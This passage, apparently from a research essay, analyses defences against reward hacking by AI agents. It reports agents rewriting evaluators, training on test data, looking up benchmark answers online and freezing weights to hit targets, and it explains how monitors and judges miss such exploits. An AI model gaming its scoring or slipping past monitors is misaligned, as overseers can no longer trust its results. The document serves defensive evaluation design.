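Interference with scoring calls for a different defence, which is to compute the score where the agent cannot change it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this defence on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agents used two small open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, and could edit any file in their workspace. In some runs the researchers locked the evaluator by scoring with an untouched external copy of the code, in others they blocked access to test data during training, and in a third group they did both.

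A scripted attacker succeeded in every run that used only one of two defences, locking the evaluator or blocking the test data. It trained on the test data when only the evaluator was locked, and rewrote the evaluator when only the test data was blocked. Using both defences stopped it in all 120 runs for each model.

Ordinary agents, told only to improve the score, tried to change the evaluator in about half of the runs and never tried to read the test data during training. Locking reduced successful tampering to zero and raised the median running time by 25 to 31 per cent. In control runs where the agent made no edits, the full set of defences added only about 2 per cent to the running time, so most of the extra time came from repeated checks on active agents.

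The attempt rate may not carry over to other agents. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit that changed how the evaluator computed or reported the score as an attempt, and they used two agent designs in equal numbers, so one design could account for all the attempts. The zero is more reliable than its sample size suggests. The 3/*m* rule, applied to 240 clean runs, would still allow a rate of 1.2 per cent. But the lock replaces the agent's reported score with one from code the agent never touched, so editing the workspace copy cannot succeed however many trials the search makes, and a loophole that a design removes completely in this way needs no audit budget.

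Locking the evaluator leaves some attacks possible. Atinafu and Cohen note that their file monitoring can miss reads by a separate process, and they did not test attacks on the operating system. A locked evaluator must still open the agent's submission. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a recurring flaw in which the evaluator loads the submitted file in a format that can contain executable code, which gives the agent control during scoring. It also found that ordinary logs almost never show whether an attempted exploit affected the score. Certifying a run therefore requires both inspecting the code beforehand and keeping detailed records of the run.

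A model can get answers from the network even if the scoring code is safe. NIST reports that Scale AI, another testing organisation, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Many of the benchmarks were hosted on Hugging Face, and blocking the site lowered performance by about 15 per cent. Since the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, designers have had to treat the machine and network around an evaluator as part of the evaluator.

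### Model judges and monitors

A second model that judges the candidate by reading it can in principle catch all three kinds of loophole. Gabor and colleagues found such judges more useful than held-out tests. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed none of the known hacks. Across all problems, it missed two of the 12 confirmed cases, both on a problem with a faulty test. With only 12 cases, its true miss rate could be between 2 and 48 per cent. The task was also easy, since GPT-5 read only a contest problem and a short solution file.

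Research agents leave much longer records. HackBench, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether a model can find the commands that make up a hack in a full transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 169 transcripts from 13 machine-learning tasks. The median transcript contains over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the hack. In 41 transcripts, the agent hacked on its own. In the other 128, a model inserted a hack into an existing run and altered the later output to match.

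Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, 70 per cent of the commands it flagged were part of the hack, and it flagged 73 per cent of the hack's commands. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures for each transcript before averaging, was 64.88 out of 100. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and the other six models scored below 53.

These figures measure how well monitors locate a hack, not how well they detect that a run contains one. All 169 transcripts contain a hack, so the test cannot show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest run. A monitor that points to the wrong command may still have detected that something was wrong, so an operator who only wants to discard bad runs may do better than the scores suggest, though repairing the evaluator requires knowing where the hack is.

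A judge that misses a fixed share of exploits multiplies the number of trials needed to get one past it by a fixed factor. Suppose 1 per cent of trials produce an exploit and the judge misses one in six. The chance that an exploit gets past the judge then reaches 95 per cent after about 1,800 trials, compared with about 300 without a judge. The actual increase may be smaller, because a search with access to the judge's verdicts will drift towards exploits the judge cannot recognise.

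The central argument of *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), is that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves during training, so the evaluator has to develop along with it. The team wants a reward to be practical to use at scale, reflect what the user wants and withstand optimisation. In its account, tests scale and are fairly robust but cover only a small part of the user's intent; model judges scale and come closer to that intent but can be exploited; and expert review is faithful and robust but cannot scale.

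One of their experiments used a monitor that read each transcript during reinforcement learning and penalised actions such as searching for the original fix. A reviewing agent regularly looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed with a flagged hack fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share that passed without a flagged hack rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, so an operator who watched only that rate would have preferred the worse model.

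However, the same monitor was used both to penalise hacks and to count them. Any hack it missed would be counted as honest work, and training against the monitor rewards such hacks. If people, or a monitor not used in training, checked a sample, they would give a better estimate of how many hacks remained.

The conclusion about fixed rewards is also stronger than a search operator needs. In training, the model changes without a set limit. In a search with a fixed model and a fixed number of trials, the evaluator only has to resist exploitation by that model for that many trials, and 59 clean runs can be good evidence that it does.

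### When a modest evaluator is enough

Many searches end with one candidate that a person will examine anyway. The evaluator then only has to guide the search towards good candidates, and a false pass wastes some of the reviewer's time. Mathematicians have used AlphaEvolve in this way. The first scoring program for the Erdős polygon problem was easy to fool, but a reviewer could easily recognise an invalid polygon.

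Suppose exploits outscore all honest work and appear in one trial out of 1,000. A reviewer examines the highest scorer and moves on to the next if they recognise an exploit, but they miss one exploit in ten. Without review, the search can run 51 trials before the risk of a false result reaches 5 per cent. With review, it can run about 510, and the reviewer examines only one or two candidates on average. An audit would need about 30,000 trials to support a 510-trial search without review.

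If defences fail independently, combining them multiplies these gains. When 1 per cent of trials produce exploits, a search of 1,000 trials needs that rate cut by a factor of about 200 to keep the risk of any exploit getting through within 5 per cent. Thaman's hardened environments cut exploits by a factor of eight, a judge that misses one in six gives another factor of six, and the reviewer gives a factor of ten, for a total of 480. But defences often fail on the same exploits. An exploit that looks like ordinary work is likely to get past both the judge and the reviewer.

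Review also requires the right expertise. Li and colleagues report that METR watched agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Some agents froze the model's weights or stopped training as soon as the model reached the target. METR needed the contest's maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from legitimate optimisation. Even expert review may not be enough for a large program. The people who supervised Claude's C Compiler didn't notice that it accepted invalid programs.

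Formal proofs are the best case for a simple evaluator. A small program can mechanically check each step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Finding a proof may take millions of attempts, but the checker accepts a false one only if the checker has a bug or the proof relies on an unsound assumption. The Qwen Team considers a perfect verifier unrealistic and cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of behaviour for every program. The theorem doesn't rule out proof checking, because a checker can reject any program that comes without a proof.

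The remaining loophole is in the statement to be proved. Gabor and colleagues retell an early story about GenProg, which was run to repair a sorting program and produced one that always returned an empty list. The evaluator checked only that the output was in order, which is true of an empty list. The same program could be formally proved to return output in order. The statement must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Those two conditions fully specify sorting, but nobody can write down everything that users want from a web browser or a medical record system.

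A proof may also cover the wrong thing. Böhme mentions a theft of $31 million from the Ethereum network in 2017. Experts had formally verified the protocol's cryptography but not its implementation, which the attacker exploited.

### The cost of each choice

A search of 1,000 trials, run one after another at $2 and five minutes each, costs $2,000 and takes 83 hours. The table shows what each defence would add.

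| Defence | Loopholes it addresses | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests, run once on the winner | Candidates fitted to the visible tests | 738 tests with known answers, for an error of 5 points |
| Tests for missing kinds of input | Blind spots that someone has thought of | The author's time, and a harder task for the agent |
| Locked evaluator | Interference with the scoring code | 21 to 26 hours, at the overhead Atinafu and Cohen measured |
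| Model judge on the winner | Some of each kind | One long model call, and some honest work rejected |
| Expert review of the winner | Some of each kind | Usually one or two reviews |
| Clean audit of complete searches | Any that the agent reaches and a reviewer recognises | About $118,000 and 59 reviews |
| Formal proof | Everything that the statement covers | A complete statement, and the loss of correct work without a proof |

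Adding tests for missing inputs has the least predictable effect. In SpecBench, new visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap on the database task but widened it on the compiler task. Held-out tests are also scarcer in practice than the table requires. SpecBench averages 93 per task, enough to estimate a single winner's score to within 14 points.

The choice between an audit and expert review depends mainly on how often the operator will use the evaluator. If a review costs $200, the audit costs about $130,000, the price of 650 reviews. A team running a few dozen searches should therefore have an expert review the winners. A company that runs thousands of searches against one evaluator can save money with the audit, and with automated attacks that find the common loopholes first. But it has to repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the evaluator, and if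 it makes such changes every month, expert review may again be cheaper.
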